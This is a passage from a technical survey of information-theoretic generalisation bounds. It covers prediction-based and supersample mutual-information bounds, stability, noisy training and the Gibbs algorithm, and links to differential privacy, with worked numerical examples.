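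Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, therefore measure only what the predictions reveal. Let Fᵢ be the model's predictions on the two inputs in pair i. Their result implies that, for a loss between 0 and 1,

|E[L_μ(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2I(Fᵢ;Uᵢ|Z̃)).

This measure ignores information in the weights that does not affect the predictions. For example, a threshold classifier could encode its whole training set in the distant decimal places of its cut-off, with almost no effect on its predictions. The measure is also much easier to estimate. In binary classification, Fᵢ has four possible values and Uᵢ has two, so an analyst can estimate their dependence by training repeatedly with different coin flips.

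The measure needs both predictions in the pair. If a learner memorises its training examples and gives the same answer to everything else, its predictions on left-out examples are constant, so they carry no information about the flips, even though its generalisation gap can be large.

In one test of the bound, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a convolutional network with about 200,000 parameters to distinguish images of handwritten 4s from 9s. They fixed the random seed to make training deterministic. The bound was not vacuous even with 75 training examples, and the results were largely the same for a network with about 3 million parameters.

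In another experiment, they took a ResNet-50 network already trained on the ImageNet image collection and trained it further on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With 20,000 training examples, the expected gap was 5% and the bound was 16%. The bound was about three times the gap at every sample size they tried. Bounds based on the weights would have been infinite or trivial here.

The comparison with a finite weight-based bound used a different training method, which adds noise at every step. After one pass through the 20,000 images, the gap was around 0.02, the prediction-based bound about 0.1 and the weight-based bound about 0.45. On the handwritten digits, however, the weight-based bound was better for the first 12 passes, when the prediction-based bound was large despite a very small gap.

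These experiments help explain why the networks generalise, but they do not reduce the data needed to estimate the gap. An analyst who has the n left-out examples could estimate it directly by testing the model on them.

The losses on a pair contain no more information about the flip than the predictions do, since anyone who has the examples can calculate the losses from the predictions. The difference between the two losses contains even less. For 0–1 loss, it shows which example the model got wrong if it got exactly one wrong, but it is zero whether the model got both right or both wrong. Each step can tighten the bound but makes it less general. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* points out that a loss-based bound applies only to the loss it uses, while a weight-based bound covers any suitable loss.

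Hellström and Durisi also replace the square root with a more accurate formula. Let L̂ be the expected training error and L the expected error on new data. They prove that

d(L̂ ‖ (L̂ + L)/2) ≤ (1/n) Σ I(Λᵢ;Uᵢ|Z̃),

where Λᵢ is the pair of losses and d(p‖q) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. The table shows the resulting upper limits on L when the average information is 0.01 nats per pair.

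| Training error | Square-root bound | Binary KL bound | Zero-training-error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 5% | 0.191 | 0.124 | does not apply |

### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

For 0–1 loss, the slack can disappear completely. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, compare training and population risk using a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds* gives a general version for learners that ignore the order of their examples. In the supersample setting, the information between one example's loss and its coin flip is exactly

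h((L̂ + L)/2) − ½h(L̂) − ½h(L),

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Take the classifier from earlier with 2% error on its training data and 10% on new patients. Its losses reveal 0.0154 nats per example. A square-root bound converts this into a gap of up to 0.176, while the exact formula returns the true gap of 0.08.

This precision has limited practical value, because calculating the information requires both error rates, one of which is unknown. The result mainly shows that the looseness of earlier bounds came from their formulas and from irrelevant information. Dong and colleagues extend the exact result to any bounded loss by converting losses into binary variables. For bounds based on the model itself, they also condition on one example instead of two, which can only lower the information.

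*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds* also connects the measures in this section. It divides n + m examples into k equal blocks and leaves out m of the examples. Setting m = k = n gives the pairs described above. For a finite set of models, letting m grow without limit recovers the basic bound when k = 1 and the per-example bound when k = n.

The choice of m and k can greatly affect the bound. Leaving out a single example is easier to analyse, because there are only n + 1 possible selections instead of 2ⁿ. But if the data are coin flips that land heads with probability 0.4, the learner outputs their average, and the loss is squared distance, the leave-one-out bound approaches 0.58 as n grows, while the true gap is 0.48/n. For the normal mean, simulations with blocks of three examples, one of them left out, gave a smaller bound than either the per-example or the pair-based measure. Another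 version of the unified bound removes a constant factor and is about 13% smaller with blocks of four, two of them left out.

Liu and colleagues bound the probability of a large gap rather than the average gap. For any γ, an older inequality bounds this probability by γ times its value under independence, plus the probability that the density ratio exceeds γ. The logarithm of this ratio is the information density from the previous section. Liu and colleagues replace the second term with one that also accounts for how far the ratio exceeds γ. If the ratio is 2γ whenever it exceeds γ, their term is half the size of the old one.

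Liu and colleagues also apply their inequalities to attacks that try to identify training examples. Suppose that, with probability 0.9, an attacker flags at least 80% of the training examples, and that the supersample information is small compared with n. Such an attacker must also wrongly flag many unseen examples. An earlier result guaranteed this with probability up to about 0.72, and the new one guarantees it with probability nearly 0.9 for large n. They caution that the tightness of their bounds for practical algorithms needs further numerical study.

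Other recent work changes the measure of dependence or the quantity it applies to. *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (Wang and Mao, 2024) extends supersample bounds to other divergences and to unbounded losses. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lp Correlation Vα* (2026) uses a measure related to variance. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) replaces losses with factuality scores to bound how well a language model can discriminate between facts.

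### Which measure to use

The best choice depends on the learner and on what an analyst can calculate.

| Learner | Measure to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses from a short list of models | I(S;W) | Becomes large or infinite for precise real-valued outputs |
| Computes an average or another smooth summary | I(W;Zᵢ) | Can be infinite if the output copies an example |
| Depends on a few examples, or has a low VC dimension | I(W;U\|Z̃) | Often reaches its maximum for deterministic networks |
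| Deterministic neural network | I(Fᵢ;Uᵢ\|Z̃) | Requires many training runs to estimate |
| Network with very low training error | I(Λᵢ;Uᵢ\|Z̃), with the binary KL bound | Applies to one loss function only |

A 1/n rate requires information that does not grow quickly with n. It also requires either a very low training error or an excess loss whose variance is small when its mean is small.

Per-example and per-pair measures are best suited to bounding the expected gap. Hellström and Durisi note that high-probability bounds based on them are typically loose, so a guarantee for a single dataset usually needs a measure of the whole training set.

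If a student is trained only on its teacher's outputs and has no other access to S, the data-processing inequality ensures that I(W;Zᵢ) and I(W;U|Z̃) are no larger for the student than for the teacher. Prediction-based measures, however, can be larger for the student. A teacher could predict all 2n examples correctly, so that those predictions reveal nothing about the coin flips U, while encoding the flips in its labels for other inputs. A student trained on those labels could decode the flips and make mistakes only on the left-out examples. The analyst must therefore measure the information in either the student's own predictions or everything the student receives from the teacher.

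## Limiting information through noise and stability

Analysts can rarely calculate I(S;W) exactly because it depends on the unknown distribution μ. They can instead design the learning algorithm so that I(S;W) cannot exceed a known bound, usually by making the algorithm's output less sensitive to each example, less precise, or both.

### Uniform stability and information stability

The classical measure of sensitivity is uniform stability. A deterministic learner A has uniform stability γ if

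|ℓ(A(s), z) − ℓ(A(s′), z)| ≤ γ

for every example z and all datasets s and s′ that differ in one example. Its expected generalisation gap is then at most γ. To see why, replace one training example with a fresh one and retrain. The removed example is now new data for the retrained model, so the expected gap is the average effect of such a replacement, which cannot exceed γ.

Xu and Raginsky call a learning algorithm information-stable if I(S;W) ≤ ε, either for one data distribution μ or for every μ. The basic theorem then bounds the expected generalisation gap by √(2σ²ε/n). Information stability limits how much the output depends on the dataset, on average over datasets drawn from μ, whereas uniform stability limits changes in the loss and must hold even for very unlikely datasets.

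A learner can be stable without having low mutual information, and vice versa. Suppose the data are continuous numbers between 0 and 1, the learner outputs their average, and the loss is the distance |W − Z|. Replacing one of n examples changes the average, and therefore the loss, by at most 1/n, so γ = 0.0001 for n = 10,000. But I(S;W) is infinite, as it was for the average of heights. Adding noise to the average obscures its later digits, which makes the information finite.

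Suppose a learner predicts "healthy" for everyone or "ill" for everyone, whichever label is more common in its training data. If the labels are almost tied, changing one can reverse every prediction, so γ = 1 and the uniform-stability bound is vacuous. But the learner has only two possible outputs, so I(S;W) is at most 0.693 nats, which limits the gap to 0.006 for n = 10,000.

Uniform stability has an advantage when a guarantee must hold for a single dataset. For a bounded loss, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give a bound on the generalisation gap of order γ·log n + 1/√n, which grows only logarithmically as the allowed failure probability shrinks. The earlier example of a learner that fails badly on rare datasets shows that bounding mutual information alone cannot achieve this.

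### Rounding the output to a codebook

Rounding keeps the information finite by restricting the output to a finite list, or codebook. The earlier grid for d = 100 weights, which had a point within distance r = 0.01 of every possible setting, limited the information to 760 nats. Making the grid ten times finer adds d·log 10, or 230 nats. If moving the weights by a distance r changes the loss by at most ρr, rounding to the earlier grid raises the loss by at most 0.01ρ. A coarser grid with r = 0.1 lowers the 0–1 loss bound for n = 10,000 only from 0.19 to 0.16, while the maximum increase in loss from rounding grows tenfold to 0.1ρ.

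A codebook can also come from part of the data. Xu and Raginsky describe a classifier that uses the first half of the dataset to list one model for each distinct pattern of predictions on that half, then picks the listed model with the lowest error on the second half. For threshold classifiers and 10,000 examples, the list has at most 5,001 entries, so the choice contains at most 8.5 nats of information about the second half. The expected generalisation gap on that half is at most 0.029. The method can lose accuracy because the list may omit the best threshold and because only half the data is available for the final choice.

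This method doesn't limit the information about the first half, and no accurate method can limit the total for every distribution. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) cites a proof by Livni and Moran that any learner of threshold classifiers must leak an unbounded amount of information.

### Adding noise to a stable output

Suppose a learner computes f(S) and outputs W = f(S) + noise, where the noise in each coordinate is normal with standard deviation τ. Let Δ be the furthest that removing one example can move f(S). Removing one example then changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most Δ²/(2τ²), which is the divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation τ and centres Δ apart.

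Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, convert this kind of stability into a ceiling on mutual information. If removing one example changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most ε, averaged over the n examples, then I(S;W) ≤ εn. Their proof first shows that W carries at most ε nats, on average, about each example given all the others. For independent examples, the chain rule then limits the total to εn. With normal noise, this gives

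I(S;W) ≤ nΔ²/(2τ²).

Substituting this into the basic theorem shows that the gap is at most σΔ/τ. For the average of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, Δ is at most 0.0001. The table shows how the noise level affects the gap and the loss |W − Z|.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Information, at most (nats) | Limit on the gap | Added loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.0008 |
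| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.08 |

The sum of the last two columns is at least about 0.013 at any noise level, whereas uniform stability limits the gap to 0.0001 without any noise. So for this learner, noise mostly compensates for a weakness in the information bound rather than preventing overfitting.

*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar problem in gradient descent for convex losses with bounded slopes and weights in a bounded region. If the slope and radius are at most 1, uniform stability limits the gap to 0.08 for n = 10,000 after 100 million steps of size 0.000001. The paper constructs problems where bounds based on I(S;W) or the supersample measure cannot recover the 1/√n rate. Adding normal noise to the final weights does not help, because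 noise large enough to sufficiently reduce the information about the data changes the loss too much.

A designer can also add noise to the data before training. If the model is trained only on S̃, a noisy version of S, the data-processing inequality gives I(S;W) ≤ I(S;S̃). *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) interprets dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and data augmentation as other ways to reduce I(S;W). That interpretation alone does not give a numerical upper bound on I(S;W).

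### The Gibbs algorithm

Instead of choosing a noise level and then checking its cost, a designer can include the information in the training objective. Xu and Raginsky start with

E[L_S(W)] + I(S;W)/β.

Here β is a positive parameter, not a failure probability. Increasing it puts more weight on fitting the data and less on limiting how much is revealed about the data.

The learner cannot minimise this objective directly, because I(S;W) depends on μ. Xu and Raginsky therefore replace I(S;W) with an upper bound. They choose a reference distribution Q over models before seeing the data, and penalise the average KL divergence between the learner's output distribution and Q. This average equals I(S;W) plus the divergence of the overall distribution of W from Q, so it is never smaller than I(S;W).

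The learner can now minimise the objective separately for each dataset s. Define

P_s(w) = Q(w)·exp(−βL_s(w)) / E_Q[exp(−βL_s(W))].

For any output distribution P, the definition of KL divergence gives

E_P[L_s(W)] + D(P‖Q)/β = D(P‖P_s)/β − log E_Q[exp(−βL_s(W))]/β.

The last term does not depend on P, and the divergence D(P‖P_s) is smallest when P = P_s. This solution is the Gibbs algorithm, which picks models at random but favours those with low training error. With β = 100, if two models have equal probability under Q and training errors of 10% and 12%, the algorithm picks the first about 7.4 times as often as the second.

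Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, calculate its expected gap exactly:

E[L_μ(W) − L_S(W)] = (I(S;W) + I′(S;W))/β,

where I′ is the KL divergence that defines mutual information, taken in the reverse direction. The proof compares the average of log P_S(W) for the real pair (S, W) with its average for an independent pair. The terms that depend only on W or only on S cancel, leaving β times the gap.

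Since I′ is never negative, I(S;W) is at most β times the gap. Call the gap G. The basic theorem then gives G ≤ √(2σ²βG/n), so G ≤ 2σ²β/n. For losses between 0 and 1, this is

G ≤ β/(2n).

It follows that I(S;W) ≤ β²/(2n). With β = 100 and n = 10,000, the mutual information is at most 0.5 nats and the generalisation gap is at most 0.005. A more general argument from differential privacy, covered in the next section, gives only the weaker bound √(β/n) on the gap, which is 0.1 here.

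The algorithm pays for this small gap by sometimes choosing models with higher training error. If w* is the model with the lowest true error, Xu and Raginsky show that the expected true error exceeds that of w* by at most

log(1/Q(w*))/β + β/(2n).

For 1,000 equally likely models and n = 10,000, the best β is about 372, which limits the excess error to 0.037. Choosing the model with the lowest training error limits the excess error to 0.019. But if the designer had good reason to give w* a probability of one half, the Gibbs limit would fall to 0.012.

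The bound β/(2n) becomes vacuous as β grows, although the gap itself may stay small. Aminian and colleagues illustrate this by estimating the mean of normal data under squared loss. With n = 100, a data variance of 1 and a normal Q of variance 1, the exact gap is 0.018 at β = 5 and approaches 0.020, the gap of the ordinary sample average, as β tends to infinity. At β = 5, the algorithm's randomness adds 0.09 to the expected loss but reduces the gap by only 0.002.

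### Noisy empirical risk minimisation

Another option is to add independent noise to every model's training error and choose the model with the lowest noisy error. Xu and Raginsky analyse exponential noise with mean bᵢ for model i and show that, for losses between 0 and 1,

I(S;W) ≤ Σ log(1 + L_μ(wᵢ)/bᵢ).

The noise raises the expected training error by at most the value of bᵢ for the best model.

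The ceiling is loose because it includes the information in all the noisy errors, even though the learner outputs only which one is smallest. Suppose 1,000 models each have a true error of 50%, and noise with the same mean is added to each error. The ceiling falls below the simple limit of log 1,000 only when that mean exceeds about 72, although the errors before noise can't exceed 1.

The result is more useful for very long lists that start with the models the designer expects to be best. Adding more noise to later models keeps the sum finite even for an infinite list. With bᵢ = i^1.1/n^(1/3), the excess error is at most (i^1.1 + 3)/n^(1/3) if model i is the best. For n = 10,000 and i = 1, this bound is 0.19. The guarantee for ordinary empirical risk minimisation is this weak only when the list contains about 10³⁰⁰ models.

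### Noisy gradient descent

It is usually impractical to sample exactly from a Gibbs distribution over the weights of a large network. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics approximates such sampling under suitable conditions by adding normal noise to each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, bound the information by adding up what each step reveals. The update at step t is

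W_t = W_{t−1} − η_t·F(W_{t−1}, Z_t) + noise,

where η_t is the step size, F is usually the gradient of the loss, Z_t is the example or batch used at that step, and the noise in each of d coordinates has standard deviation τ_t.

They assume that the length of F is at most K and that the choice of examples does not depend on the weights. As Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2023), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage*, note, practitioners commonly enforce the first condition by clipping long gradients. The proof then has three steps:

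- The final model is a function of the full sequence of weights, so I(S;W) is at most the information in that sequence.
- The chain rule splits this information into steps. Given the previous weights, W_t depends on the data only through Z_t, so step t contributes at most I(W_t;Z_t|W_{t−1}).
- The gradient adds at most η_t²K² to the average squared length of the update, and the noise adds dτ_t². A normal distribution has the largest entropy for a given average squared length, which limits the information.

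The result is

I(S;W) ≤ Σ (d/2)·log(1 + η_t²K²/(dτ_t²)) ≤ Σ η_t²K²/(2τ_t²).

For example, with K = 1 and η_t = τ_t = 0.01, each step adds at most 0.5 nats. After 1,000 steps the total is at most 500 nats, which gives a generalisation bound of 0.16 for 0–1 loss and n = 10,000.

The simplified ceiling does not depend on d, but the loss of accuracy from the noise does. For a convex loss and a learner that outputs the average of its weights, the noise adds dτ²/(2η) to Pensia and colleagues' limit on the optimisation error. In the example above, this term is 0.05 for 10 weights and 5 for 1,000 weights.

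The upper bound also counts the information from every step in full, even though later noise obscures information from earlier steps. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (Wang, Gao and Calmon, 2021) accounts for this loss and replaces the fixed limit K with measures of how much the gradients vary across the data. The resulting bounds can be numerically vacuous, but they correlate strongly with the true generalisation gap. For instance, they are lower for networks trained on correct labels than for those trained on corrupted ones.

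### Flat minima and training without added noise

These limits on information do not cover ordinary SGD, because the information at each step can be infinite when the data and previous weights determine the next weights exactly. One solution is to add noise only in the proof. Training stays the same, but the bound must include a penalty for the difference between the actual and noisy weights.

Fu and Zheng (2023), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Iterative Learning Algorithms with Bounded Updates*, add this imaginary noise only to the final weights. If V is the variance of the total weight update across datasets and runs, their bound is

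√(σ²V/(nτ²)) + penalty.

For small noise, the penalty is about τ²/2 times the difference in total curvature between the training loss and the population loss. More noise reduces the first term but increases the penalty. Noise adds least to the penalty in flat directions, where moving the weights barely changes the loss.

In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this flatness more directly. They found that smaller training batches reduced the true generalisation gap but increased an earlier bound of this type. Before adding noise, their proof shifts the weights, mostly along flat directions, to cancel differences between training runs. The shift can depend on anything in the run, including the training data. The resulting bound has a trajectory term for the remaining variation, a penalty for the shift and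 a flatness term for the noise. The bound is smaller when the weights vary between runs mainly in flat directions.

Peng and colleagues trained six ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at each setting and measured the generalisation gap in a capped cross-entropy loss. The new bound followed the true gap as batch size and learning rate changed, and was only a few per cent above it. But the product of the trajectory and flatness terms was close to zero, so almost all of the bound came from the shift penalty. Calculating that penalty requires gradients of the unknown population loss, which they estimated from validation data. The experiment therefore supports flatness as an explanation for generalisation, but it does not provide a guarantee computable from the training set alone.

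The same technique recovers the 1/√n rate for the convex problems that Haghifam and colleagues studied. For each training example, the proof replaces the final weights with their average over possible values of that example, holding the others fixed. Given the other examples, the averaged weights carry no information about that example, so the only remaining term is the error introduced by the replacement, which stability limits.

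Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, lets the virtual noise adapt to earlier training steps. Because those steps depend on the data, the noise level can reveal information about it, and the general bound includes an extra term to account for this.

### Several learners sharing one dataset

The chain rule also applies when several learners use the same dataset, even if each one sees the outputs of those before it. For outputs W₁, …, W_k,

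I(S;W₁,…,W_k) = Σ I(S;W_j | W₁,…,W_{j−1}).

Suppose a team uses its training data to choose one of 20 network designs, which reveals at most 3.0 nats. It then trains the network with enough noise that training reveals at most 50 more nats, whichever design it chose. These limits add, so the final model carries at most 53.0 nats about the data. We later use the same rule to separate a teacher's information from what its student adds.

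The terms must be conditional because, as with the matching coins earlier, two outputs that reveal nothing separately can reveal something together.

Feldman and Steinke's stability condition avoids this problem because it must hold for every dataset and every earlier output. The limits ε for successive learners can therefore be added and the sum multiplied by n. Feldman and Steinke apply this to an analyst who asks k questions about population averages, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers. Their algorithm adds noise in proportion to each quantity's standard deviation in the sample, with a small minimum.

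For 100 questions and n = 10,000, these settings limit the total information to 33 nats. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.009 for a trait that half the sample has, and 0.002 for one that 1% has. If the noise level were instead the same for every trait, its standard deviation would have to grow as √k, where k is the number of questions, to keep the total information constant. Four times as many questions would then double the noise in each answer.

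## Limiting information through differential privacy

Noise and stability limit information in ways that depend on the details of the learning algorithm. Differential privacy reduces those details to one number. A randomised learner is ε-differentially private if, for any datasets s and s′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible outputs,

P(W ∈ O | S = s) ≤ exp(ε)·P(W ∈ O | S = s′).

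Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, changing one example raises the probability of any output by at most about 10.5%. The condition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one example, so an analyst can verify it without knowing the data distribution μ.

The simplest private algorithm is randomised response. Someone with a yes-or-no answer reports it truthfully with probability exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The report is true 73% of the time for ε = 1 and 52.5% for ε = 0.1.

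### From privacy to information

Dwork and colleagues prove a ceiling that holds for any data, including dependent examples:

I(S;W) ≤ εn.

Replacing at most n examples, one at a time, turns any dataset into any other. Each replacement changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most exp(ε), so the whole sequence changes it by a factor of at most exp(εn). The probability of an output given the actual dataset is therefore at most exp(εn) times its average probability over all datasets. Mutual information is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most εn.

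For independent examples, there is a much smaller ceiling when ε is small:

I(S;W) ≤ ε²n/2.

The proof considers one example at a time. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, show that if two distributions agree to within a factor of exp(ε) on every event, their KL divergence is at most ε·tanh(ε/2), which never exceeds ε²/2. This bound limits the information W carries about one example, given all the others. If the examples are independent, summing these limits with the chain rule bounds the information W carries about the whole sample, as in Feldman and Steinke's stability argument.

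The ε² term appears because positive and negative log ratios nearly cancel. In randomised response with ε = 0.1, the log ratio of a report's probability under the true answer to its probability under the other answer is +0.1 with probability 0.525 and −0.1 with probability 0.475. The average is about 0.005, or ε²/2.

The smaller ceiling, ε²n/2, can fail when the records are not independent. Suppose 100 records are all copies of one fair coin flip, and a learner outputs heads with log-odds equal to 0.1 times the number of heads minus 50. Changing one record shifts the log-odds by 0.1, so the learner is 0.1-differentially private. But because the records are identical, the log-odds are always +5 or −5, and the learner reports the flip correctly 99.3% of the time. The mutual information between its output and the records is 0.65 nats, which exceeds the smaller ceiling of 0.5 nats. The general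 ceiling of 10 nats still holds.

### Why a fixed ε gives no 1/√n rate

Substituting ε²n/2 into the basic theorem gives

|E[L_μ(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ σε.

For 0–1 loss, the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.05 when ε = 0.1 and 0.5 when ε = 1. The sample size cancels because the bound on mutual information grows in proportion to n, so the gap bound shrinks at a 1/√n rate only if ε does too. For example, ε = 0.01 with n = 10,000 limits the information to 0.5 nats and the gap to 0.005.

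We can improve the constant by comparing the output distribution for one value of an example with the average distribution over all values, rather than with the distribution for another value. Hoeffding's lemma, which also gives σ = 1/2 for losses between 0 and 1, then lowers the bound on mutual information to ε²n/8 and the bound on the generalisation gap to σε/2.

Any generalisation bound that holds for all private learners must depend on ε. For example, suppose the learner that memorises fair coin flips as labels for n fixed inputs records each label by randomised response. It is then ε-private with respect to the labels. For any n, it errs on a fraction 1/(1 + exp(ε)) of the training labels and on half of fresh ones. The table compares its true generalisation gap with the bounds for 0–1 loss.

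| ε | Bound from εn | Bound from ε²n/2 | Bound from ε²n/8 | True gap of this learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

A privacy bound can greatly overstate the gap for other learners with the same ε. Adding Laplace noise (which has a symmetric exponential distribution) with an average size of 0.0001 makes the average of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 private with ε = 1. Uniform stability limits the gap to 0.0001 for the loss |W − Z|, but the best privacy bound in the table is 0.25. A bound that depends on the learner only through ε must also hold for the learner that memorises labels, so it can't be as small as this average allows.

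### Comparison with the direct bound for the Gibbs algorithm

The Gibbs algorithm, which gives more weight to models with low training error, is a useful test case because we already have a direct bound on its generalisation gap. For losses between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes a model's training error by at most 1/n, so its weight exp(−βL_s(w)) changes by a factor of at most exp(β/n), as does the normalising constant. The algorithm is therefore differentially private with ε = 2β/n. The last two columns use β = 100 and n = 10,000.

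| Method | Limit on the gap | Information, at most (nats) | Value of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, with εn | √(β/n) | 200 | 0.1 |
| Privacy, with ε²n/2 | β/n | 2 | 0.01 |
| Privacy, with ε²n/8 | β/(2n) | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Direct bound | β/(2n) | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The crude upper bound is of order 1/√n, even though the gap is of order 1/n. With the best constant, privacy gives exactly the same limit as the direct bound.

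### Approximate privacy

Many practical algorithms do not satisfy pure ε-privacy. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026) note in *From Privacy to Generalization* that adding normal noise does not satisfy it for any finite ε. Moving the centre of a normal distribution even slightly can change probabilities far out in the tails by an arbitrarily large factor. The usual remedy is (ε,δ)-privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right side of the definition. DP-SGD, the standard method for training private neural networks, clips each example's gradient and adds normal noise. Practitioners usually state its guarantee as (ε,δ)-privacy.

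If the records are dependent, even a tiny δ can remove the limit that differential privacy places on information. De (2011), in *Lower bounds in differential privacy*, starts with a list of about 2ⁿ⁽¹⁻η⁾ strings of n bits, any two of which differ in at least η²n/8 places. The database is a random string from this list. The algorithm answers many questions about the database and adds Gaussian noise to each answer. The noise is large enough to hide a change in one bit but too small to hide the difference between two strings on the list, so someone who knows the list can almost always recover the entire database from the answers.

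De proves that the answers can carry at least n(1 − 2η) bits, for any ε and η between 0 and 1, even when δ is exponentially small in n. The list works like an error-correcting code, in which the other bits help recover a hidden one. This construction does not apply to independent examples. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) gives an upper bound on information for (ε,δ)-private algorithms and states that the bound holds only when the records are independent.

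With independent records, a ceiling on I(S;W) must still account for how much information each record contains. Consider an algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing about it. It satisfies (0,δ)-privacy, because changing a record matters only if the algorithm publishes that record. The information it leaks is exactly

I(S;W) = nδH(Z),

where H(Z) is the entropy of one record. If n = 10,000, δ = 10⁻⁶ and each record is an image with 10,000 nats of entropy, the algorithm leaks 100 nats on average. The basic generalisation bound is then 0.07. But replacing an example affects the output with probability at most 10⁻⁶, so the true expected gap cannot exceed 10⁻⁶ for a loss between 0 and 1. For continuous records, H(Z) is infinite and the basic bound fails completely.

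The supersample measure avoids this problem because each pair hides only one coin flip, however large the records. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use such pairs to reduce general data to binary data. For fair bits, they give the ceiling nδ·log 2 + n(1 − δ)ε²/8. In effect, the algorithm reveals each flip completely with probability δ and otherwise reveals it through ε-private randomised response. The supersample bound is then

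|E[L_μ(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ √(2δ·log 2 + (1 − δ)ε²/4).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.05, regardless of the entropy of the records. For the algorithm that publishes records at random, the bound is 0.0012 instead of 0.07.

### Max-information and guarantees for one dataset

A bound on I(S;W) gives weak high-probability guarantees because mutual information is an average. Differential privacy limits the likelihood ratio, which allows much stronger guarantees. From here on, β is again a small probability rather than the Gibbs parameter.

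Dwork and colleagues define the β-approximate max-information between S and W as the smallest k for which every event E satisfies

P((S, W) ∈ E) ≤ exp(k)·P((S, W̄) ∈ E) + β,

where W̄ is again an independent copy of W. Let E be the event that the absolute gap exceeds α. For 0–1 loss, its probability under independence is at most 2·exp(−2nα²), so its actual probability is at most 2·exp(k − 2nα²) + β.

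For ε-private learners and independent examples, Dwork and colleagues prove that k is at most ε²n/2 + ε√(n·log(2/β)/2). Lampert and colleagues reduce the first term to ε²n/8 and replace log(2/β) with log(1/β). The table shows the resulting limits on the absolute gap for n = 10,000, which hold with 95% probability. The 5% failure probability is split equally between β and the other term.

| ε | Dwork and colleagues | Lampert and colleagues |
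|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The corresponding limit for a model chosen independently of the data is 0.014, so at ε = 0.01 privacy makes a trained model's error nearly as reliable as that of a model fixed in advance. If ε is of order 1/√n, the required number of examples grows only logarithmically as the allowed failure probability shrinks.

*Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) shows that pure max-information (β = 0) is also at least as large as maximal leakage, so an ε-private learner's maximal leakage is at most εn. The approximate version behaves differently and can be infinite even when maximal leakage is finite.

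For (ε,δ)-privacy, *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) gives an upper bound of order ε²n + n√(δ/ε), but without explicit constants and only for certain values of β. Lampert and colleagues provide the constants. With ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10,000, their result raises the 95% limit only from 0.039 to 0.040.

They also prove that no finite ceiling is possible if β is below nδ. This is because the algorithm that publishes records at random publishes at least one with probability close to nδ. A published continuous record has zero probability of exactly matching a record in an independent dataset, so β must be at least the probability that a record is published. In the example, nδ is 0.01, so this method cannot guarantee a failure probability below 1%. A stronger guarantee requires a smaller δ.

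Analysing the noise directly can give better results than converting it to ε and δ. One example is the average of 10,000 numbers with added normal noise of standard deviation 0.01, for which the previous section limited the expected gap to 0.005. The bound by Lampert and colleagues for normal noise gives about 4.1 nats of approximate max-information at β = 0.025. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the absolute gap is at most 0.021 with 95% probability.

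Lampert and colleagues apply the same approach to DP-SGD to obtain PAC-Bayesian bounds for deep networks. These bounds normally require a reference distribution chosen without looking at the data. They instead learn this distribution privately from the training data and add a penalty for its max-information. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for networks with up to 13 million parameters.

### Data with few possible values

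At fixed ε, the gap bound can still fall as n grows if the records have few possible values and the learner ignores their order. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and Skoglund (2021), in *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Private Algorithms for Discrete Data*, represent a dataset by how often each value occurs. If a record has q possible values, there are at most (n + 1)^(q−1) lists of counts. I(S;W) is therefore at most (q − 1)·log(n + 1), even without privacy.

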